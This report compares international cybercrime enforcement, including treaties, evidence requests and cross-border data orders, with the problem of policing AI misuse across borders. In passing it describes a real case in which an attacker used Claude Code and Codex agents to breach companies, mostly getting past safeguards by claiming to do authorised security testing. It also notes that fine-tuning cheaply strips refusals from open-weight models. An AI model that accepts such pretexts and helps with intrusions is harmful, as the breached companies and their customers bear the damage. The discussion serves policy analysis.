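# What International Cybercrime Enforcement Teaches About Governing Cross-Border AI Misuse

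## What is cross-border AI misuse, and why compare it with cybercrime?

Cross-border AI misuse is the use of an AI system to commit a crime, or to do comparable harm, when the people, companies and machines involved are in more than one country. States have little experience policing it, but it has a lot in common with cybercrime, which they have policed across borders for some twenty-five years through treaties, requests for evidence, joint seizures of servers, arrests and sanctions.

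In a simple case of cross-border AI misuse, a man in Kenya asks an AI model run by an American company to find a way into a Japanese retailer's network. He launches the attack from a server he rents in the Netherlands and copies the retailer's customer records. The victim is in Japan, so Japanese police have the strongest reason to investigate. The other three countries might also open cases, since part of the conduct took place on their territory, but none has much reason to hurry. The evidence is in several places. The retailer's logs show a Dutch IP address, the Dutch hosting firm knows who rented the server, or at least what name he gave, and the American company may still have his requests and the model's answers. As long as he stays in Kenya, only Kenyan police can arrest him.

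Jurisdiction is the legal term for a state's power over people, property and events. A state can often apply its criminal law to an act abroad that does damage at home, but it cannot send its officers abroad to search, seize or arrest unless the other state agrees. Japan could therefore charge the man within days but wait a long time to obtain the evidence or take him into custody.

A real case from 2026 comes close to this one. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions of two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent is a program through which a model carries out tasks on a computer, in this case scanning networks and writing attack code. The researchers believe the attacker is a young man in Addis Ababa, while both AI companies are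 American. The attacker ran the agents on someone else's server. The sessions document break-ins at 14 or more companies but do not confirm that the attacker made any money.

The server's owner noticed the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and passed this evidence to the researchers. The attacker had also asked Claude to help edit his CV, which gave his full name and location. Without the CV, he would have been harder to trace, because his copy of Claude Code had previously belonged to a software developer, and Anthropic's account records might well have led to the developer first.

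### The crimes and the models

*Cyber / online crime*, by the Crown Prosecution Service of England and Wales, divides computer crime into two groups. Cyber-dependent crimes, such as hacking and spreading malware, can be committed only with online devices, which are both the tool and the target. Cyber-enabled crimes are older offences, such as fraud, that computers make possible on a larger scale. Using AI does not move an offence from one group to the other. The break-ins at the 14 companies were cyber-dependent crimes, and still would have been if the attacker had typed every command himself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps built to cheat its users, which is cyber-enabled fraud.

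Much AI misuse is cybercrime, which is the best reason to compare the two. But besides hacking and scams, Anthropic lists influence operations, surveillance, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as misuse. Some of these are crimes in one country and government policy in another, and the cybercrime record is less useful for governing those.

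The important difference between models is who runs them. A hosted model runs on a company's computers, and users reach it over the internet. A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published, so anyone can download, run and change it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open-weight is a looser term than open source, since developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and code. A model can be both open-weight and hosted, because companies also sell access to open-weight models running on their own machines.

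Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are built into the model's weights, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests. Others are part of the service around the model, such as prompt filters or a team that closes accounts. Anyone with the weights can run the model without that service. They can also weaken the trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of doing this as minimal. Developers cannot recall weights once they have published them.

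### Three routes, and what each leaves behind

An offender who wants a model's help can get it by three routes, and they leave very different records.

On the hosted route, the offender uses a model that a company runs. The company can see prompts, answers, account details, payment details and network addresses, and how much of this it keeps depends largely on its own policy and the law. This access is why Anthropic could identify the operations it describes, cut them off and share intelligence with authorities. Records may also exist on the user's side. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's security researchers studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online, from machines running Claude Code, Codex and similar tools. Records are weaker evidence of who the offender is. In one of Anthropic's cases, the attackers stole a victim's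 access key for an AI service and used the victim's account for about three weeks.

On the rented-computer route, the offender downloads a model's weights and runs them on machines rented from a hosting or cloud firm. The model's developer sees none of this activity. The hosting or cloud firm knows the customer's account, payments, hours of use and network connections, but it does not ordinarily read what the customer types into a program on the machine. Prompts survive only if the offender's software saved them and the disk still exists when investigators arrive.

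When an offender runs downloaded model weights on their own machine, hardly anyone else holds a record of it. A model hub (a website that stores and distributes models) may have logged the download, along with downloads by many innocent people. The prompts and answers are stored only on the offender's disk, if at all. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) adds that this makes attribution harder, because users can disable watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output) and avoid logging their activity.

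These differences suggest testing any enforcement measure by identifying its target and checking whether that target exists on the route the offender took. The five possible targets are a suspect, a server, a stored record, a payment and a tool.

| Target | Hosted model | Downloaded weights, rented computers | Downloaded weights, own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Exists | Exists | Exists |
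| Server running the model | The AI company's | The hosting firm's | None apart from the offender's computer |
| Stored record of use | Prompts, answers and account data at the AI company | Account and billing data at the host; prompts only if the rented disk still holds them | Whatever is on the offender's disk |
| Payment for use | Subscription or usage fees | Rental fees | Usually just the purchase of hardware |
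| Tool (the model) | The company can alter it or cut off access | The host can shut down one copy | Police can seize one copy, with the machine |

An order to hand over a suspect's prompts is a strong measure when a company hosts the model, but if the suspect runs a model at home, there is no company to send the order to. An arrest works however the suspect gets access to a model, provided the state where the suspect lives is willing to make it.

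The table covers only the running of the model. An AI company can't see what a thief does with downloaded weights on a private computer, but the thief still has to reach the victim over a network, store the stolen data and collect money. Each of those steps can leave ordinary evidence, such as a server, a record or a payment.

### How far downloadable models trail hosted ones

In late 2026, open-weight models are months behind hosted models. If they were years behind, most of this would matter little, because serious offenders would have to use hosted models, which can be monitored.

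In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how far open-weight models trail hosted ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models of February. In the longer tests, a model must break into a simulated network by itself. One of these requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model from November 2025. These results put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats the simulated networks as the weaker evidence because it has few of them and they had no defenders.

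Other testers have reached similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of a hosted model from February, though it matched the model's overall ability to that of one from December 2025. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examined the successor, GLM-5.3. The newest result, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, equalled Anthropic's hosted model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither finished the hardest one. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while downloadable models have become more skilled. For anyone defending a network,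 the rise in skill matters more than the size of the gap.

For general ability, the lag looks shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. The measure also excludes proprietary models that companies have built but not released.

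None of these figures applies directly to an offender at home. Moonshot's site, Kimi, describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning it has roughly three trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, while a good consumer graphics card has a few dozen gigabytes. Most people who want to run the best open-weight model will therefore need to rent computers, which leaves records. Smaller models do fit on home computers, and according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a 2025 analysis found that they match the frontier within a year or less. The lag is thus a few months on rented machines and perhaps up to a year on an ordinary home computer. A state or a rich gang can buy the larger hardware and doesn't have to wait for smaller models to catch up.

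Attackers often don't need a frontier model. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, security newsletter writer Tom Uren says he thinks the Addis Ababa attacker could now get the same automation from a model running locally. His judgement is weaker evidence than a test, but it fits the measured lags.

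Axios reports that the hackers in Cisco's sample worked mostly with closed models, whose weights are private. This finding calls for caution because people who run a model at home and make no mistakes leave nothing for researchers to find.

### The Five Eyes warning

This shrinking lag is part of the background to an unusual public warning. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint statement on 22 June. They expect the most advanced models to transform both attack and defence, and they write of the time left: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They say AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack.

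The Five Eyes cyber security agencies admit that the remedies are familiar. Organisations should expose fewer systems to the internet, install security fixes faster, replace software that no longer receives them, limit who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. The statement is addressed to business leaders, contains no recommendations for police or prosecutors, and does not mention open-weight models. Uren reads it as a concession that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking models out of the wrong hands, and calls the attempt to do so unwinnable. He may be right, but his argument covers only the tool, and there are four other targets.

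### Where the comparison is weak

Most of what police seize in cybercrime cases has few legitimate uses. A booter, for instance, is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. Closing one harms hardly any law-abiding customers. General AI models, by contrast, have many legitimate uses. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers diagnosing diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run offline on a phone. AISI worries about misuse but still lists private hosting, adaptation to special tasks and some kinds of safety research among the real benefits of open weights. Removing a model from circulation would mainly harm people who use it for purposes like these.

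One exception De Gregorio mentions is Xanthorox, an AI system designed for attacks and for running on private machines. Sellers offered it on darknet forums in early 2025. A product like that is much closer to a booter than to a general model, so the lessons from booters should apply to it fairly well.

The mixture of uses also makes misuse hard to recognise, even for a company that can read every prompt. In the Addis Ababa case, Claude flagged nine policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions and Codex flagged one. The attacker mostly got past them by saying that he was doing authorised security testing. Help Net Security points out that thousands of real testers say the same every day. The OALABS researchers oppose broader refusals for that reason, arguing that defenders would lose more than attackers, who could switch to less restrictive models. Possession of a stolen password list needs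 explaining, whereas a request to look for weaknesses in a server may be a crime or routine work, depending on whether the server's owner agreed to it.

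## What have the cybercrime treaties achieved?

In a cybercrime treaty, states agree to make the same acts crimes, to give their police similar powers over electronic evidence, and to help with one another's cases. The treaty binds governments, and it affects hosting firms and AI companies only through the laws their own governments pass to comply with it.

Agreeing on offences matters because of dual criminality, the rule that one state helps another only if the act is a crime in both. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread from Manila to millions of computers. The Philippines had no law against releasing such a program, so prosecutors dropped the case against their main suspect, and the United States could not extradite him. A treaty closes this kind of gap by getting both states to outlaw the conduct beforehand. The two laws can give the offence different names, as long as both punish the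 same conduct.

Police powers matter because a state that promises to gather evidence for another state's criminal case can't do so if its own police have no legal means of getting it. The formal process for requesting this help is called mutual legal assistance (MLA).

The same offences apply however an offender got hold of an AI model. Breaking into a retailer's network, for example, is illegal access on all three routes. But the route affects which treaty partner can help. The home state of an AI company or a hosting firm can obtain that firm's records. When the offender runs downloaded weights on their own machine, usually only the state where they live can help, because only its police can seize the machine.

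### The Budapest Convention, part by part

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafted the first international treaty on cybercrime, the *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001). It opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001, and most people call it the Budapest Convention. Its preamble gives its aim as "a common criminal policy".

Chapter I defines terms. A computer system, for example, is any device or group of connected devices that runs a program to process data automatically. This definition is broad enough to cover a server running an AI model.

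Chapter II sets out what each state must put in its national law, starting with nine offences. Five are cyber-dependent crimes: illegal access, illegal interception, damaging data, seriously hindering a computer system, and making, selling or holding tools for these acts. The other four cover forgery, fraud, child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement. Illegal access means intentional access "without right", so a security tester hired by the system's owner commits no offence. States may narrow some definitions, for example by punishing access only where the intruder got past a security measure, or the deletion of data only where it did serious harm.

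The same chapter gives police the power to preserve, demand, search for and intercept data, and it makes each state claim jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory. Chapter III covers cooperation, including extradition, MLA and a network of police contacts available 24 hours a day. States must help each other obtain electronic evidence of any crime, so detectives investigating a murder can request help if the evidence is on a foreign server. Chapter IV sets the rules for joining, and a state outside the Council of Europe needs an invitation.

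Membership has kept growing. The convention had 69 parties in December 2023, including every EU state except Ireland, according to Cybil Portal, a database of cyber training projects. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party on 6 May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). Two more states had signed without ratifying, and 13 others had been invited to join. The United States, Canada, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria are all parties. Russia, China and India are not, so the convention does not oblige them to help other countries.

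### What changed in the countries that joined

The effect on national law is the easiest to see because, as CADE notes, a state has to align its offences and police powers with the convention to join. The Philippines and Ghana both joined in 2018. The Philippines had passed a cybercrime act in 2012 that closely follows the convention's list of offences, and Ghana passed its Cybersecurity Act in 2020.

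This order of events fits the idea that the convention shaped the laws, but doesn't prove it. A government may pass a cybercrime law and join the convention because it already wanted a modern law. Russia has punished unauthorised access to computer data since 1997 without ever signing. States can also criminalise more than the convention requires, as the Philippine act did with online libel.

There is less evidence about investigations. The Council of Europe's page *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* says that "only a very small share" of reported cybercrime leads to prosecutions or court decisions. It attributes this to the territorial limits on police powers, since evidence may be in several countries or in an unknown one. The Council sponsors the convention, so this is a notable admission two decades on. But the page gives no figure and does not separate members from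 non-members, so the treaty may still have improved its members' results.

The evidence is weakest on whether the treaties reduce crime, partly because the effect is hard to measure. Countries that join often train police and open reporting channels at about the same time, and recorded crime can then rise because more victims come forward. The benefit may also appear in another country's statistics. If Ghana's police arrest more fraudsters, the people this protects may be in Britain.

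### How Russia got a UN treaty

Russia helped draft the Budapest Convention but was the only Council of Europe member that never signed it. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, reports in *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* that Russian officials had concluded that one article infringed their country's sovereignty. Alexander Seger, the former executive secretary of the convention's committee, says they misread it.

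Russia then wrote its own treaty. It presented a draft in July 2016 at a forum in St Petersburg run by the FSB, its security service, and submitted a text to the United Nations in October 2017. That text went well beyond hacking and even covered administrative offences, which are minor breaches normally punished with a fine. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to have a committee write a new convention. Supporters included China, Iran, North Korea and Syria. The EU's members, the United States, Canada, Britain and Japan voted against.

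After losing the vote, the opponents joined the drafting. Australia, a Budapest party since 2013, had voted no. According to EU Cyber Direct, it then pressed for open and inclusive talks. The opponents got much of what they wanted. Meduza lists eleven kinds of offence in Russia's 2021 draft that are missing from the final text, including extremism, incitement to subversive activity, drug trafficking and the "rehabilitation of Nazism". Iran, with Russian and Syrian support, tried to delete human-rights language from two articles, but more than 100 countries voted against it each time.

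The committee approved the text in August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December. The signing ceremony took place in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Russia signed there but remains dissatisfied. It objects even to the title, which limits the treaty to "certain crimes", and it plans to attach reservations (statements that exclude or change particular provisions) when it ratifies.

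### Many signatures, few ratifications

A government signs a treaty to show that it intends to join. The state takes on the treaty's duties only once it has ratified the treaty, usually after a vote in its parliament, and the treaty is in force.

Kenneth Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories and three ratifications on 4 December. The signatories include the EU itself, two-thirds of its members, Britain, Canada and Australia, but not the United States. Many signed late. On 14 September, the Hindustan Times article *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* (2026) explained why India had still not signed after five years of negotiating the text. India signed on 25 September, one of thirteen states to do so within four days, according to the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* entry in the Dutch government's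 treaty database.

Ratification has stalled at three states. Qatar ratified in February 2026, and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. The convention will take effect on the ninetieth day after the fortieth ratification, and under the rule in the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, the EU's own ratification would not count in addition to those of its members. Three is also far short of the threshold of 30 that Russia wanted, as Digital Watch recorded during the talks. A slow first year doesn't mean a treaty will fail. The UN convention against organised crime also needed forty ratifications, and it was in force less than three years after opening for signature.

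The first three states attached conditions, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database, which suggest that the law may not be uniform. Qatar rejects the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law, national legislation and its social values. Azerbaijan will treat damage to data as a crime only if the harm is serious. Vietnam will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with states that do the same. All three refuse the clause that would let another state take a dispute to the International Court of Justice.

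The database also has no record of a signature by Ethiopia, where researchers think the attacker who used Claude Code and Codex lives, or by Kenya, home of the hypothetical attacker on the Japanese retailer.

The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol has also been slow to gain ratifications. It would let police in one country ask a service provider in another directly for a customer's details, and it would add other faster ways of getting evidence. The protocol needs only five ratifications to take effect, according to Global Security Mag (2022). eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* records two in 2023, from Serbia and Japan. Hungary and Costa Rica followed in February and April 2026. In November the Council of Europe still listed only four ratifications, although there were 52 signatories. Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report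 2025* (2025) had anticipated the protocol's introduction in August 2026.

| | Budapest Convention | Second Additional Protocol | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work | 1997 | 2017 | Russian text at the UN, October 2017; General Assembly mandate, December 2019 |
| Adoption | 8 November 2001 | 17 November 2021 | 24 December 2024 |
| Opening for signature | 23 November 2001 | 12 May 2022 | 25 October 2025 |
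| Ratifications needed | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Ratifications so far | 82 parties (May 2026) | 4 (November 2026) | 3 (December 2026) |
| Entry into force | 1 July 2004 | Pending | Pending |

The original convention entered into force two years and seven months after signature. The protocol has the same ratification threshold but is still not in force after four and a half years. France, Germany, Britain and the United States are among the states that have signed but not ratified it. The delay is probably because ratification means changing national law, and few parliaments treat it as urgent. These governments are unlikely to oppose the protocol's aim, since they have long complained about how slowly evidence crosses borders. A new treaty on AI misuse would face the same delay, which is a problem because AI models change a great deal in four years.

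### The two treaties compared

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Nine | Eleven: adds grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering; drops copyright |
| Evidence for other states | Electronic evidence of any crime | Electronic evidence of the treaty's own offences and of crimes with a maximum sentence of four years or more |
| Refusing a request | Allowed for political offences, or to protect sovereignty, security or other essential interests | Allowed on similar grounds of national interest, and where the request seems meant to persecute someone |
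| Safeguards | National law, with reference to the European and UN human-rights treaties | National law, in line with international human-rights law; a clause against reading the treaty as permission for repression |
| Membership | Council of Europe members, and others by invitation | All states |

The UN treaty and the Budapest Convention have nearly identical provisions on hacking. The Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty (version 7 August 2024)* shows them side by side. Much of the UN text repeats the Budapest wording, with "information and communications technology system" in place of "computer system". A state that has already joined the Budapest Convention will need to change little in its hacking laws.

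The rule on sharing evidence has caused the most argument. Its four-year threshold extends the UN Convention far beyond computer crime, which Meduza suggests could be called a diplomatic win for Moscow. But the Budapest Convention has no threshold, and critics worry more about the UN treaty mainly because of who will use it. Each state sets its own maximum sentences, so a government can bring criticism of the army within the rule by making it punishable by five years in prison.

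A state that receives such a request can refuse it. The critic's conduct is probably not a serious crime under its own law. Article 40 also lets it refuse if it has "substantial grounds" to think that the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or certain other characteristics. Iran, Russia and Syria tried and failed to remove this provision too. But the article permits refusal without requiring it, so it does not stop two governments that both jail their critics from helping each other.

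### The human-rights objections, and what governments reply

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned against the convention. They warned that governments would use it against dissidents, journalists and independent security researchers, who sometimes look for weaknesses in systems without the owner's permission. They asked negotiators to narrow the treaty's scope and strengthen its protections, or to reject it.

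Their case rests largely on Article 24, which subjects police powers to safeguards in each state's domestic law. Those safeguards must protect human rights and respect proportionality, but they need to include domestic review by a court or another independent body only "as appropriate". Such review offers little protection where courts do what the government wants, and a foreign victim of surveillance may never learn that it happened. Other states could in principle complain to the International Court of Justice, but the three that have ratified so far have all ruled that out.

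Canada gave the fullest reply by a government about to sign. At a UN crime commission meeting on 4 June (United Nations, *CCPCJ35*, 2026, automatic transcript), it called the convention balanced, pointed to its human-rights safeguards, and said the convention complements the Budapest Convention. Canada signed six weeks later. The United States, which was still reviewing the treaty, told the same meeting that the text clearly forbids states from using it for repression, and promised to oppose anyone who tried.

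Western negotiators defended the convention's rights clauses against repeated attempts to delete them, and the clauses give a democratic government solid legal ground for refusing a bad request. They do much less to protect people from their own government, whether those people still live under it or have fled to a state that is friendly with it. Such governments could already cooperate without a UN treaty, though, so the additional harm may be smaller than the critics fear. The convention is not yet in force, so there are no cases to judge by.

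### The fight over rules and a protocol

According to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, a Conference of the States Parties will review how governments carry out the convention once it is in force. In January 2026 a committee met to write the conference's rules of procedure but failed to agree on them. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) attributes the deadlock mainly to draft Rules 16 and 17, which would decide how far non-governmental organisations can take part.

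States disagreed over how long an organisation's accreditation should last, when the organisation could speak, and whether to restrict references to the situation in particular countries. Such a restriction could force an organisation with evidence of police abusing the treaty to describe the abuse without naming the country. A proposal from Mexico became the basis for further talks, which have continued informally and largely out of public view. In June, Russia stressed that the process is intergovernmental, while Canada called for open participation.

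Governments are preparing to expand a treaty that is not yet in force. The General Assembly has ordered work on a protocol that could add offences, and the first session opens in Vienna in January 2027. Russia's draft covers terrorism, extremism, drug and arms trafficking, encouraging suicide and offences involving historical content. It restores about half of what negotiators removed from Russia's 2021 draft. Russia also wants a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts that use computers and cause substantial harm. China's list includes online gambling and intellectual property, and both countries propose new offences involving AI.

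Propp sees the meeting as another chance for Russia to try to control information. The United States sees no case for a protocol. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand are willing to discuss one but want proof of need first. Britain, for instance, would ask whether the convention is insufficient and then whether other international agreements leave a gap. The need for a protocol is hard to show when no police force has yet used the convention. Even if Russia got its text adopted, the protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, and those most likely to ratify it already punish the conduct it lists.

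## How do investigators get evidence from another country, and how long does it take?

An investigator who needs data from a foreign company can go through that company's government, ask the company directly or, under some newer laws and agreements, send it a binding order. Going through the government takes about ten months on average, while the EU's newest order gives the company ten days to respond. *The Use of Electronic Evidence in the European Area of Freedom, Security and Justice*, an article in the journal eucrim, cites a European Commission estimate that 65% of requests for electronic evidence go to providers in another jurisdiction.

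The rules depend on the kind of data. Subscriber data identify a customer, for example by name, address or means of payment. Traffic data show when the customer connected and from which network address. Content is what the customer's messages and files contain, and most countries protect it more strictly than the other two. Police officers who answered Europol's survey about 2024 mostly wanted the less protected kinds: connection logs, telephone numbers and the network address from which a user first registered.

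### One request, step by step

Suppose the man in Kenya who attacked the Japanese retailer used an American email account to rent his Dutch server. Japanese police would need mutual legal assistance (MLA) from the United States to get his messages from that account.

The investigator first writes a request, which must identify the account, describe the crime, quote the Japanese law and explain why the messages are likely to be evidence. Once translated into English, the request goes to Japan's central authority, the government office that handles such requests. That office checks it and sends it to its American counterpart, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs.

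Lawyers there check the request against the treaty and American law. They need a search warrant to get the content of an account, and a judge will grant one only on probable cause, meaning specific facts that make it likely the account holds evidence of a crime. Investigators from countries with a lower threshold often include too few facts in their requests. The Americans then send questions back through both central authorities, which delays the request until the answers arrive.

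Once the file is complete, an American prosecutor takes it to a judge, who issues the warrant. The company then searches its systems and hands over the messages. American officials may remove material that the warrant doesn't cover, and the rest goes back through the two central authorities to the investigator. If the messages point to another provider in a third country, the investigator has to make a new request.

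The company probably accounts for little of the ten months, since EU law now expects companies to find and hand over the same kinds of data in ten days. Most of the delay must come from drafting, translating, checking and waiting in queues. The ten-month figure is from 2013, when a review group appointed by President Obama gave it as the average for requests to the United States, and today's average may differ.

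Judges and prosecutors still complain that mutual legal assistance (MLA) is slow. In 2024, Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, asked judges and prosecutors in the EU about their main problems with MLA. For requests to countries outside the EU, 73% named the length of the procedure, 38% the lack of timely answers in urgent cases and 37% partial replies. The exact percentages are unreliable because only 63 people answered, all of them volunteers, but length was also the most common complaint in earlier years.

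Inside the EU, most states use a quicker procedure called the European Investigation Order. A judge or prosecutor fills in a standard form and sends it to a colleague in the other state, who has 30 days to accept it and another 90 to carry it out. Denmark and Ireland don't take part, so requests to Ireland have had to go by MLA. This matters because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

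The European Commission's *E-evidence* page lists an average of ten months for MLA, up to 120 days for an investigation order, and ten days for the new European Production Order, or eight hours in an emergency. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is an average of actual times and the others are legal limits that authorities and companies can miss. A quarter of the judges and prosecutors in the survey said that authorities don't always respect the deadlines for investigation orders.

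### Freezing the data first

Companies delete logs on their own schedules, so the data may be gone before an MLA request arrives. The Budapest Convention therefore lets police in one country use its 24-hour network to ask their counterparts in another to have data preserved. The data must then be kept for at least 60 days while the requesting state prepares its MLA request, and after that until the other state decides on it.

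A preservation order doesn't reveal anything to the foreign police, so states can grant it with fewer checks than a search. For instance, they generally can't require dual criminality at this stage, although the convention allows some exceptions. Under the convention, if the preserved traffic data show that a provider in another country carried the communication, the state holding the data must quickly disclose enough to identify that provider. Japanese police could then contact the next country within days, without waiting for the first MLA request to finish.

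The order can only save data that still exist. In Europol's survey, 41% of the judges and prosecutors had asked a foreign provider for data in 2024 and found them already gone. Another 43% had made no such request that year, so roughly seven in ten of those who had asked had lost some data. A third of those who lost data said the loss significantly affected the outcome of a case, and just over half reported delays or complications.

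Longer retention would help investigators, but it affects everyone who uses the service. EU law once required telecoms companies to keep traffic data for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck that law down in 2014 as too great an intrusion on privacy, and national rules have differed since. In April 2024 the court accepted that states may require internet providers to keep everyone's IP addresses, as long as the providers store the addresses strictly apart from data that would reveal people's private lives. The European Commission has been studying whether to propose new EU-wide rules.

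### Asking the company directly

Police can also ask a foreign company for data directly. American law lets companies voluntarily give foreign police subscriber and traffic data, but generally not content. In Europol's survey, 57% of police named direct requests as the type they used most in 2024, against 14% for mutual legal assistance (MLA). Judges and prosecutors relied more on the formal routes. They need evidence that a court will accept, and only 14 of the 27 EU states had laws that clearly allowed their authorities to collect data through direct requests to foreign companies.

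EU authorities made 303,289 requests by this route in 2024, according to Europol's tally of transparency reports from Airbnb, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Reddit, Snap, TikTok and Yahoo. That was about three and a half times as many as in 2018. The share that succeeded rose from 58% to 76% over the same period. There were also 28,608 emergency requests in 2024, usually about an imminent threat to someone's life, which was 32% more than the year before.

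These are the best figures available on direct requests, but they have serious gaps. Google and Meta account for 82% of the requests, and Apple, Microsoft, X and specialist AI companies are missing. Each company also defines success for itself. Google and Meta count any request for which they produced some data, so a request for six months of logs that yielded one name may count as a success. Europol gives no figure for how long the companies took to answer. Success rates range from 83% at Google to 10% at Reddit, so we can't predict from the total how a request to a small hosting firm would go. In AI misuse on rented computers, that firm may hold the only outside record.

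Some requests fail because of investigators' own mistakes. Companies told Europol that officers address the wrong legal entity, leave out the details needed to identify an account, or ask for a "full dump" of data. Judges and prosecutors' most common complaint about direct requests was that it was hard to find out how and where to send them.

Impostors can also exploit fast procedures. In 2021, hackers posing as police officers got customer data from Apple and Meta by sending forged emergency requests. Companies told Europol that verifying who sent a request was still one of their main difficulties, and the agency now gives them a list of genuine police email domains.

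### Who may demand data held abroad?

Under a voluntary system, the company decides whether to hand over data. Several governments have argued that they can compel it to do so, even when the data or the company is abroad, and the leading cases ended in their favour.

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant has no force in Ireland and that the government should use its mutual legal assistance (MLA) treaty with Ireland. The government replied that it didn't need to search anything in Ireland, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States.

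The first two courts agreed with the government, but an appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it. The government obtained a new warrant under that law, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot without deciding it.

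Belgium went further by pursuing companies with no office there. In 2007 a Belgian prosecutor investigating online fraud asked Yahoo, in California, to identify the people behind several email accounts. Yahoo told the prosecutor to use MLA. After eight years of trials and appeals, including some acquittals, Belgium's highest court upheld a €44,000 fine in December 2015. The court reasoned that Yahoo took an active part in Belgian economic life because it used a Belgian web address, offered its service in local languages and showed advertisements aimed at Belgians. The court concluded that Yahoo had therefore accepted Belgian law, and that the demand did not violate American territory because no Belgian officer had to act in the United States.

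In the Skype case, Belgian courts extended this reasoning from users' names to the content of their calls. In 2012 an investigating judge ordered Skype, then based in Luxembourg, to help intercept the calls of suspects in an organised-crime case. Skype said that Belgian law didn't apply to it and that its system made interception technically impossible. The courts rejected both defences, holding that a company that chose to do business in Belgium could not rely on an obstacle it had created. The highest court upheld a €30,000 fine in 2019.

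Neither Belgian case got investigators evidence quickly. The fines were too small to worry a large company, and Belgium had little power over companies without property or staff there. But the idea that a company is accountable to the countries where it serves customers has since spread to EU law.

### Agreements that let orders cross borders

American law generally forbids American companies to give content to foreign police. The second part of the CLOUD Act lets the United States sign agreements that lift this ban for trusted governments. Under the agreement with Britain, British police can send a suitable order straight to an American company, without an American judge or the Justice Department reviewing the individual request. The order's legal force comes from British law, and the agreement makes it lawful for the company to comply.

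The order must concern a serious crime, be subject to review by a court or other independent authority, and identify a specific person, account or device. It may not target an American citizen or someone in the United States. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. For stored data, British law normally gives the company seven days to respond after receiving a judge's order. The agreements have so far been used mainly for wiretapping, though lawmakers promoted them as a cure for slow evidence requests. By October 2024 Britain had sent American companies more than 20,000 requests, nearly all for live interception.

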